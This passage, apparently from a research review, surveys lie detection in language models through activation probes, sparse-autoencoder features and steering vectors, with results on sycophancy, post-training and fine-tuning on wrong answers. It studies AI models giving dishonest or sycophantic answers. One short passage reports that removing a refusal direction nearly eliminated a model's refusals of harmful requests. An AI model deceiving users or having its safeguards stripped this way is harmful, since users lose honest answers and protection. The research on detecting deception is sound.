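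Long and colleagues instead chose features by their behaviour, picking the two in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose average strength differed most between the honest and dishonest prompts. For example, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and one at layer 32 mainly under the dishonest prompt. Long and colleagues suggest that the middle layers suppress a truth cue and later layers amplify the deceptive answer.

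These features may respond to the instruction rather than to truth. To find a feature for truth, one would compare true and false statements under the same prompt. Long and colleagues also did not test whether changing the features changes the answers.

*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* reports features for contradictions and paradoxes, using the same four categories as Lee. The most specific feature was active on 9% of the paradoxes and on none of the other prompts. This is weak evidence, because the feature missed most paradoxes and was selected from 16,384 features using the same small set of prompts on which it was tested. The paper calls the features candidates rather than established detectors.

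Another approach combines a few features instead of relying on one. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) asks a model whether a proposed answer is factually correct, takes the sparse code just before the reply, and fits a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. The resulting truth direction uses only a small number of features, so it is easier to interpret than an ordinary probe. But it is still a probe trained on truth labels, and it can learn the same shortcuts.

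### How sparse features compare with plain probes

If sparse features matched the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and generalise better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 binary classification tasks, including telling correct from incorrect answers to science questions. Their main results come from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared these classifiers with five methods that used the activations directly.

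The comparison simulates a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this researcher would choose sparse features for 14 of the 113 tasks and end up with slightly worse results on average. Sparse features also did not help with few examples or unbalanced classes, and they did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

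An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce it by using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, but much of the advantage disappeared once the competing probes could also use all the tokens:

| Sparse-feature probe | Competing probes | Tasks won by sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| last token only | last token only | 2.2% |
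| all tokens | last token only | 19.6% |
| better of the two | better of last token and all tokens | 8.7% |

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found a similar result for deception. At one layer of Gemma-2-27B, sparse features did not clearly improve on the original activations, except with some probes in a setting that involved pressure to cause harm.

Peng and colleagues attribute such results to lost information. The code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information, and in practice it contains less. A supervised probe on the activation can pick up a small signal that the autoencoder left out, as in the example with (2.0, 2.4).

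They argue that these tests don't measure what sparse autoencoders are good for. In a classification task, the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Autoencoders are more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes a headline popular or what a model represents while it writes a rhyme. An unreliable feature does less harm there, because the researcher can check the concept it suggests directly in the data.

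Researchers already know that truth is the concept they are looking for, so this argument supports using ordinary probes for lie detection. Sparse features could still help them find out what a truth probe has learned. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most informative features was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, so punctuation helped to identify them. A similar inspection of true and false statements might reveal an uncontrolled difference in familiarity or wording. But the autoencoder was convenient rather than necessary, because Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the punctuation problem by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and seeing where it scored highest.

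### When a feature's meaning changes with context

A feature may respond to a narrower range of text than its name suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase.

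A feature that stays active but changes its meaning would be more misleading. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 on true statements and 0 on false ones in short prompts, and researchers name it "true statement". If a long conversation reverses the representation of one topic, as Lampinen and colleagues saw with probes, the feature would have a strength of 3 on false claims about that topic. Anyone relying on the name would then conclude that the model represents those claims as true. The reconstruction error may not reveal the mistake, because the autoencoder may rebuild the activation as accurately as before.

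Training the autoencoder on long conversations might produce separate features for claims that are true and claims that fit the current role. To tell the two apart, researchers would still need statements labeled true or false from both ordinary and role-playing conversations, just as they would to train a probe.

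## Whether changing the truth representation changes what the model says

Even an accurate probe may find a direction that the model does not use. Steering tests whether the model uses the direction by changing activations along it while the model runs. If the model does use it, moving a false statement's activation towards "true" should make the model treat the statement as true.

Activation patching replaces a whole activation, which helps locate the information, while steering changes one component of the activation to help identify the part that matters.

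### Why an accurate probe can be useless for steering

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a probe can predict well while pointing along a direction the model doesn't use. They consider a probe that predicts a number by linear regression. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions of variation, the probe gives each direction

weight = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction + λ/*n*)

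where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance can turn a negligible covariance into a large weight.

Suppose the target has a variance of 1. A direction that the model uses has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. An unused direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, so its weight is 10. The probe points almost entirely along the unused direction, although that direction explains only 1% of the variation in the target and the used one explains 25%. With λ/*n* = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, and the probe points almost entirely along the direction that the model uses.

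Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years rather than truth. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts that ended in "was born in 19" and replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with another person's. If the model used that direction, its prediction should have moved to the second person's decade. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error (0.07, against 0.25 for the best penalised probe), partly because they scored the probes on the data used to fit them. But swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction left an average squared error of 13.7 in the decade, the same as making no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, and using a direction trained directly to change the output reduced it to 6.4.

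As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target, which for true and false labels is the mass-mean direction. This may help explain why mass-mean directions often steer better than logistic regression. In the birth-year experiment, however, steering worked best with a moderate penalty, so the mass-mean direction is not necessarily the best choice.

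### How far steering moves an answer

Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 two labelled Spanish translations and a third statement followed by "This statement is:". They recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" and averaged this score separately over true and false statements. They then added a probe's vector to the activations over the last word and full stop of the false statements and measured the score again. The normalized indirect effect is

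effect = (false after steering − false before) / (true before − false before)

If true statements score +0.8 and false ones −0.6, and steering raises the false ones to +0.5, the effect is the rise of 1.1 divided by the original gap of 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means false statements score as high as true ones. In this example, the average answer changes from "FALSE" to "TRUE" only if the effect exceeds 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The reverse experiment subtracts the vector from true statements and measures how far they move towards the score of false ones.

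All the tests in the table used Spanish translations, whatever data the probe came from:

| Training data | Probe | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cities` | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| `cities` | mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| `cities` and `neg_cities` | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
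| `cities` and `neg_cities` | mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| `larger_than` and `smaller_than` | mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| `likely` | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| `likely` | mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

If an intervention only made the model give true and false statements the same score, the two effects would add up to exactly 1. For the mass-mean direction from `cities` in the 13-billion-parameter model, they add up to 1.67, which is good evidence that the model came to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

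The gap between the two kinds of probe is harder to interpret because the logistic regression vectors were shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average representation of a false statement would produce the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average representation of a true one. A vector at an angle φ to the mass-mean vector is therefore cos φ times as long, or half as long at 60 degrees. Some of the difference between 0.13 and 0.77 may reflect this difference in length.

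The mass-mean direction from `likely` had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, which is puzzling because that set contains no factual statements and its probes were poor at classifying truth overall. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish translations, so the model may classify these statements partly by whether the last word was expected. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation reverses, would test this. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two effects sum to only 0.95, so confusion alone could explain them.

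### Steering free answers

Labelling a statement is an artificial task, and a more useful intervention would make a model's own answers more truthful. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, attempted this with LLaMA-7B and two models derived from it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Their method has four steps:

1. Combine each TruthfulQA question with its true and false answers, and train a probe on the output of every attention head at the last token.
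2. Keep the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out pairs. The best probe reached 83.3%.
3. For each of these heads, find the mass-mean direction and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
4. While the model writes, shift each head's output by 15σ in that direction at every token.

The intervention adds a vector at each layer that doesn't change with the question, so it requires almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues scored the answers by multiplying the share that were truthful by the share that were informative, because a model judged on truthfulness alone could get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment".

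| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% to 43.5% | 31.6% to 49.1% | 25.7% to 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.5% to 65.1% | 32.7% to 66.6% | 27.8% to 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% to 74.0% | 55.6% to 88.6% | 33.3% to 38.9% |

These were large gains for the models of the time, but multiple-choice accuracy rose much less. The intervention therefore changed what the models wrote more than which of several given answers had the highest probability. One reason may be that the steered models became more cautious. The share of informative answers, calculated by dividing the first score by the second, fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna but hardly changed in Alpaca. LLaMA also replied "I have no comment" more often when steered more strongly.

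Li and colleagues compared several directions, tuning the strength separately for each. In LLaMA, the mass-mean direction raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's own direction raised it to 34.8% and a direction from CCS raised it to 33.4%. Because each direction had its own tuned strength, vector length alone does not explain the advantage of mass-mean directions. The vectors also slightly raised accuracy on other question sets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

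Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues proposed representation engineering, a broader approach to reading and controlling concepts such as honesty through directions in a model's activations. They often found these directions by contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest. A direction found this way can make a model more honest even if it represents the instruction rather than the truth of any statement.

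Newer methods still improve TruthfulQA scores. *REAL* (2025) chose attention heads differently and reports gains of about 82% and 59% on the two multiple-choice measures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *LinEAS* (2025), which learns the intervention across many layers at once, improved the same two measures by at most about 5% and 7%. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised the combined score for free-form answers by about 17% in Llama-3-8B, while more than 96% of answers remained informative. Scores for free-form answers are hard to compare with those from 2023 because the models that originally marked the answers are no longer available.

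There is also some evidence that steering vectors transfer between datasets. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applied vectors from TruthfulQA to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where they worked better than Inference-Time Intervention. It concludes that the vectors capture general features of real-world truth, but two more sets of multiple-choice trivia questions are limited evidence for such a broad claim, given how poorly many truth probes transfer to other tasks.

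The side effects have proved harder to remove. Li and colleagues had already found that their intervention raised LLaMA's prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects and found that they generally grew as steering became more effective. No steering method gave a better overall trade-off than asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. Those tests covered many concepts, but the result for truth in 2023 was similar. Putting example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering alone. Adding steering to the examples raised the score to 51.4%.

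### Narrow and general directions

When Ying and colleagues tested steering on factual questions, fourteen domain-specific directions widened the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which works across all domains, narrowed it by 0.07. If a model used one truth signal everywhere, the general direction should be the best one for steering.

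These effects are tiny. If a model assigns 80% probability to the right answer and 20% to the wrong one, a rise of 0.05 changes the 80% to 80.8%, and a fall of 0.07 changes it to 78.9%.

The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and close to zero where it preferred the wrong one. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened existing preferences and did little to correct errors. The effective narrow directions mostly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

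Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a blend of narrower ones. This can explain the result only if at least one of those directions does harm, because a blend of directions that each help slightly should also help slightly. They name a likely candidate, the direction for sycophantic lying, which reduced the preference for right answers even more than the general direction did. A direction that combines factual truth with sycophancy could easily be unhelpful on questions where the user states no opinion.

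The experiment is too limited to show that general directions are useless for steering. It used one model, one layer and one steering strength, and the reported results include no random directions for comparison. A fairer test would also include questions where the user pushes for a wrong answer. Even then, the best vector might depend on the context, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same vector had opposite effects before and after a long conversation.

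### Truth or the word "TRUE"

A vector can make a model answer "TRUE" without changing how it represents the statement. If the vector only raises the score of that word, the model will appear to treat false statements as true, and the normalized indirect effect can be close to 1. Marks and Tegmark reduced this risk by steering at the end of the statement, before the model reached the words "This statement is:", and by using vectors from plain statements with no labels, though the model's final answer was still a choice between two words.

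Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoided these words altogether. They stopped a statement before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in", pushed the activation towards or away from "true", and measured how the log-probability of "Latvia" changed. They compared it with a random continuation of the same length, because a push may raise or lower the probability of many words at once. Here is an invented example:

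| Continuation | Push towards "true" | Push away from "true" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| random | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Only 0.2 of the 0.8 gain from the push towards "true" is specific to the correct word. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided this specific part by the residual standard deviation to get a normalized *interaction* effect, which has the same initials as Marks and Tegmark's measure but is a different quantity.

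Across 16 models and three sets of statements, the three-way probe had an average effect of 0.439, compared with 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for the mass-mean probe. The mass-mean probe's strong results in LLaMA-2 may therefore not carry over to other models or to ordinary text. But the effect measure uses absolute values, so a push that made the correct word less likely would also count as an effect. It also compares the correct word with a random continuation, which is an easy test because a vector that favoured any plausible country over nonsense would pass. A plausible wrong answer, such as "Estonia", would be a better control.

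Vectors trained on a model's answers are the most exposed to this problem. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for directions that made five Qwen and Gemma models answer "Yes" to false statements when added, and "No" to true statements when removed. They also penalised changes to the models' responses to unrelated instructions. Single directions changed at least 98.6% of the answers, with little effect on those other responses. The most effective layers were 60 to 75% of the way through the network, and the best token was the last one in the prompt. By then a model may have started preparing its answer, so the directions could control agreement instead of truth. When Yu and colleagues allowed any word as an answer, the steered models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". The directions therefore aren't tied to two English words, but they could still control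 a general tendency to say yes or no rather than truth.

The first word can also determine the rest of a longer answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that controlled whether it declined to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the corresponding opening words had the same effect, without directly changing the activations. Steering had selected the opening, and the model continued from there as usual.

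### Oversized vectors and missing controls

A large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will change its output. A shift of 15 standard deviations in an attention head is far outside the normal range, as are the vectors that Ferrando and colleagues used. Later layers never received such inputs in training, so their response is weak evidence of how they use ordinary activations.

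If a direction represents correctness, adding it to a model's activations should make right answers more likely and subtracting it should make them less likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that adding and subtracting a correctness direction had similar effects, which depended mainly on how much was added or subtracted. The few answers that changed came mostly from the same handful of borderline questions.

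Random directions are another basic control. For a fairer test, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares each steering vector with control vectors of the same length, vectors fitted to shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb unrelated outputs by the same amount. The last comparison would have been useful for Inference-Time Intervention, where Li and colleagues found that random directions raised LLaMA's combined score only from 30.5% to 31.2%. Those random vectors changed the model's ordinary predictions much less than the mass-mean vectors did, with a divergence of 0.02 compared with 0.27, so the small gain doesn't show what an equally disruptive random vector would have done.

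A direction can pass such controls and still not change the model's answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) identified a direction that reliably indicated which answer the evidence supported on questions about cause and effect, but pushing along that direction did not switch the model between "Yes" and "No".

### When the network holds several copies

Changing a truth representation can leave the model's answer unchanged even if the model uses that representation, because the network may hold more than one copy of the information. Suppose later layers add up two copies of a truth signal, each of which is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The total for a true statement is 2. Removing one copy lowers it to 1, so the model still answers "true". For a false statement, changing one copy from −1 to +1 raises the total from −2 to 0, which favors neither answer.

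Yu and colleagues' results in Qwen2.5-7B seem to show this kind of redundancy. They found five perpendicular directions, and every random mixture of them that they tested changed all the answers. Only the first direction had any noticeable similarity to the mass-mean direction. In the smallest Gemma model, by contrast, the success rate fell from 100% with one or two directions to 27% with five.

But if the five directions were independent copies, removing one mixture of them should have left most of the signal, and the answers should not have changed. The directions may instead have had a constant component that favoured "Yes". Suppose every activation, for true and false statements alike, has a component of about 5 along some direction, and a large value makes the model more likely to answer "Yes". Removing the component would then push every answer towards "No", even if the direction carried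 no information about truth. Setting the component to its average over true and false statements, instead of to zero, would remove the information without causing this shift.

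## How training, scale and fine-tuning shape truth representations

Language models learn by predicting text, and a lot of that text is false, so it isn't obvious why a model would encode truth. One possible reason is that false statements tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also write that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis and shows that such clustering is enough to produce a truth direction in a very small model.

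### How judging one claim helps predict the next

Each example in the artificial data has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo".

Consider a model that has memorised the right attributes but ignores whether the first pair was true. Its best probability for the right second attribute is

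ρ + (1 − ρ)/*A*

where *A* is the number of attributes. With ρ = 0.5 and *A* = 512, it should always give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.5. A model that checks the first pair can give "Tokyo" nearly 1 after "France Paris" and only 1/512 after "France Lima". When there are many attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by about

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit per example when ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99, and zero when every example is true.

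Ordinary text offers a much weaker incentive. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether false events cluster in articles, using a collection in which annotators had labelled each mentioned event as certainly true, certainly false or something less definite. About 2.1% of the events with definite labels were false. Two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. Finding one false event therefore raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to about 4%, compared with almost 100% in the artificial data. These labels record whether a text presents an event as having happened. In "The hostages were not released", the release counts as false even though the sentence may be true. The figures may therefore partly show that denials cluster.

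### How a one-layer model separates true from false

The simplest model in the paper has one attention layer, which averages over all the tokens so far. Layer normalisation then rescales each activation to a fixed length. Each word has one vector that represents it in the input and another used to predict it, and all these vectors are perpendicular.

After training, attention adds the prediction vector for the stored answer, "Paris", when the input contains "France", and subtracts the reading vector for "France". For the attribute "Paris", it adds the reading vector for "France" and subtracts the prediction vector for "Paris". If both words are present, these contributions cancel. After "France Lima", they leave the prediction vector for "Paris" minus the one for "Lima", plus the reading vector for "Peru" minus the one for "France".

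Normalisation turns this leftover into a truth direction. At the first attribute, the activation contains the word's own reading vector and a vector marking its position. If every vector has length 1, these two together have length √2, which is the total length for a true pair. For a false pair, the four leftover vectors have a combined length of 2, which attention halves to 1 by averaging over two tokens, so the total length is √3. The component along the position vector is 1 in both cases. Rescaling the activation to length 1 reduces this component to 1/√2 = 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 = 0.58 for the false one, so a linear probe can separate the two with a cut-off between these values.

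Without normalisation, each activation here would be the sum of one part that depends on the subject and one that depends on the attribute. The activations for the true pairs France–Paris and Peru–Lima would then add up to the same total as those for the false pairs France–Lima and Peru–Paris, so no linear probe could separate true from false. The same argument applied to negated sentences when matching and polarity were separate signals.

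The rescaling also improves the next prediction. At "Japan", the model's activation vector is shorter after a true first pair than after a false one, so normalisation enlarges the "Tokyo" component more and the model predicts "Tokyo" more confidently. After a false first pair, the model predicts "Tokyo" only as strongly as "Paris", the stored answer for the first subject.

### Memorising first, separating later

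In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the word vectors and the attention pattern. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a one-layer model memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches and predicted the right attribute for more than 99% of true examples. At that stage it was just as confident when the first pair was false. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly around batch 7,500, after about a million examples, and the model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time.

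The delay grew as ρ increased, perhaps because learning the distinction then reduced the loss by less. The signal still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1. Surprisingly, the simpler model with fixed attention separated true from false even when trained only on true examples. When attention can change, a model trained only on true examples probably learns to attend to the second subject alone, because the first pair doesn't help predict what follows. It then lacks the information needed to classify that pair as true or false.

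Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers of two to nine layers, which they trained on sentences about topics such as where people work. They paired each sentence with another of the same truth value, so the experiment shows what happens in ordinary language if true sentences strongly tend to appear together, as do false ones. It doesn't show whether that tendency is as strong in real text.

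In one test of pretrained models, Llama-3-8B completed facts about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mass-mean truth vector at layer 11 tended to raise its probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first also fits simple imitation of the examples in the prompt, which Halawi and colleagues traced to particular attention heads.

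Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training show more directly how the signal develops. Each prompt contained four factual statements, and a linear probe was trained to classify the context before the last statement as true or false. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about the last word.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
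|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The table gives little support for two separate phases here, although Ravfogel and colleagues see a resemblance to them. By step 20,000, the share of facts completed correctly had reached 75% of its final value and the probe had made 77% of its final gain over chance, so the two rose almost together. The researchers suggest one reason may be that a real model is continually exposed to new facts, so it is still memorising some when it already separates true from false for others. They also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction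 can arise, but it probably arises in other ways in large models.

### Inferring the author, and what the small model leaves out

In a related proposal, Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2024) suggest that models learn to recognise kinds of author, some more truthful than others. An encyclopedia entry and a casual social media post differ in wording, which a model could use to predict how reliable the next claim will be. In the artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues, true and false examples don't differ in style, so the model can judge the source only by comparing its claims with memorised facts.

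The two proposals are compatible. A model might infer what kind of author wrote a text from its style when it hasn't learned the relevant facts, and from its accuracy when it has. But style alone can't explain why probes work on Marks and Tegmark's statements, where true and false sentences follow the same template. The model must have compared these statements with something it had learned. Inferring the author may explain why this comparison is useful in training, and perhaps why a long role-play can reverse a probe's scores.

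The artificial data also simplify the problem in ways that matter for interpreting truth directions:

- "True" just means the attribute that most often follows the subject, so a myth that people repeat more often than its correction would count as true.
- False attributes are random. Real falsehoods are often plausible, and logic rules out many others.
- There is only one kind of fact, and the small transformers also learned one kind at a time. Neither experiment can explain why statements about cities and Spanish words share a direction.

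The one-layer model also doesn't account for negation. It detects whether a subject and an attribute match, and "Paris" and "France" still match in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Its signal therefore resembles the polarity-sensitive direction t_P more than the general direction t_G. Something else in training must lead models to combine the match with the word "not". True statements tend to occur together, which could make this combination useful for prediction, but nobody has shown this in the small model.

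### Larger models and more general directions

The best-known evidence on scale comes from Marks and Tegmark, who studied statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and a matching set that used "smaller". They plotted the activations for both sets along the directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated within each set, but the direction from false to true in one set was opposite to that in the other. In the 70-billion model, both sets separated in the same direction.

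This probably happens for the same reason as with affirmative and negated sentences. A feature such as whether the first number is bigger correlates with truth in the "larger" set and with falsehood in the "smaller" set. If the model represents this feature more strongly than truth, the two sets separate in opposite directions.

The 13-billion model already separated true from false comparisons within each set, so its activations contained the relevant information. The 70-billion model differed in how far the two sets shared a direction, which is a separate change from learning more facts. A probe's score on held-out statements from the dataset it was trained on partly reflects what the model has learned, while its score on a different dataset also depends on whether the encoding is shared. One score can improve without the other. In the artificial data, for instance, the model had memorised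 nearly all the facts thousands of batches before it encoded truth.

Larger models don't always encode truth more generally, however. Transfer from cities to negated cities was worse in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 13-billion one. Part of the effect of size may also come from depth. The axes for cities and negated cities gradually align over the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, so a larger model with more layers may get further through a similar process.

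Llama-3.1-8B matched the larger but older Llama-2-13B in Bao and colleagues' tests on negations, which suggests that training matters as well as size. Ying and colleagues found similar patterns of transfer between domains in post-trained Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. In both models, probes trained on ordinary truths still did poorly on sycophantic answers.

### What post-training preserves

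Post-training changes a model's answers a great deal but seems to leave its truth direction for simple facts almost unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version and with a version trained only on example responses. They computed mass-mean directions at layer 12 and tested each on a kind of statement left out of the data used to compute it. The directions from the three versions had high cosine similarities.

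The stronger evidence comes from applying the base model's truth direction to the instruction-tuned model. A probe from the base model classified the instruction-tuned model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy across six datasets. This was at most 2.3 percentage points below the accuracy of the instruction-tuned model's own probe, and sometimes above it. Steering vectors also transferred. Du and colleagues measured how far a vector moved the answers towards the opposite label, as a share of the largest possible shift. In the instruction-tuned model, this share was between 0.62 and 0.88 for its own vectors and between 0.66 and 0.90 for the base model's. Results in Mistral-7B were similar.

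These methods can detect changes caused by post-training. Du and colleagues also studied the direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. The instruction-tuned Llama refused 98% of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction left it at 95%. Post-training therefore changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction.

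When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the post-trained one, the patches almost always had the expected effect on its true-or-false answers. Copying in the other direction often failed. Apparently, the post-trained model could still use the base model's knowledge representations but had also developed new ones that the base model couldn't use.

### What post-training moves apart

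Ying and colleagues found a much larger change when they applied probes for ordinary truths to sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base Llama models. After post-training, it was 0.59 in the smaller model and 0.62 in the larger one.

If the scores of honest and sycophantic answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, their means are 0.91 standard deviations apart before post-training and 0.32 and 0.43 apart after it, so the separation along the ordinary truth direction fell by more than half. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for a useful detector.

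Both findings can hold because Du and colleagues compared the same kind of truth in two models, while Ying and colleagues compared two kinds within each model. For example, ordinary truth might lie along (1, 0) both before and after post-training, while sycophantic and honest answers separate along (0.8, 0.6) in the base model and (0.4, 0.92) in the post-trained one. The direction for ordinary truth would then transfer perfectly between the models for simple facts, but its cosine with the sycophancy direction would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, making it a worse detector of sycophancy.

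Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not test whether moving the directions back together reduces sycophancy. In the Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they trained the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights.

Another explanation is that post-training changes how sycophantic answers arise. Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion can divert a post-trained model before it retrieves the right answer. If this happens less in base models, their sycophantic answers would more often conflict with an answer they had already retrieved, and an ordinary truth probe would have more of these conflicts to detect. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing only answers where patching shows that the model had retrieved the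 correct option.

### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Training a model on falsehoods could change its truth direction or only its outputs. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Both versions used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

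Linear probes separated the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. They also transferred to exam questions, with an AUROC of 0.99 or more in four of the models and 0.91 in the smallest. On reworded TruthfulQA questions, however, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the wording of the training questions.

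That dependence would be strange, because exam questions differ more from the training questions than paraphrases do. After losing the original computing setup, Zolfaghari may have run the paraphrase test on fine-tuned versions that were configured differently. The probe could then have failed partly because the models had changed, not just the wording.

The near-perfect scores are hard to interpret as well, since a probe that compares two models can succeed by detecting which model the activations came from. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning further pairs of models on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished the models in each pair with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. The direction separating them overlapped little with the supposed honesty direction, with average cosines below 0.05, but removing it made the honesty probes less confident. In the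 original models, where only the answers differed, the same kind of probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84. Fine-tuning itself may therefore account for much of the rise to nearly 1. Du and colleagues avoided this problem because each of their probes separated true from false statements within a single model.

The steering experiments didn't show whether training on wrong answers changed the model's internal representation of truth or only its answers. Vectors strong enough to change the rate of wrong answers often made the models repeat words or produce nonsense, and the rate didn't rise steadily with the strength of the vector. A better test would fit a truth probe to plain statements in the original model, then apply it to the same statements in both fine-tuned versions. If the training had changed only the answers, true statements would still score higher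 than false ones in both versions. The test would also need a probe newly fitted to each fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning can rotate the truth direction, as it did in persona training.

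## When an internal representation counts as a belief

Something can carry information without having beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow has no beliefs about them. Similarly, an accurate truth probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth. To count as beliefs, the activations must also do what beliefs do, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

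### Whether a text predictor has any use for truth

Some critics think a language model can't have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a system that only predicts words has no notion of truth, so saying it knows something is a figure of speech, like saying Wikipedia knows something.

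Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make money. A model trained only to predict text may likewise predict better if it keeps track of which claims are true.

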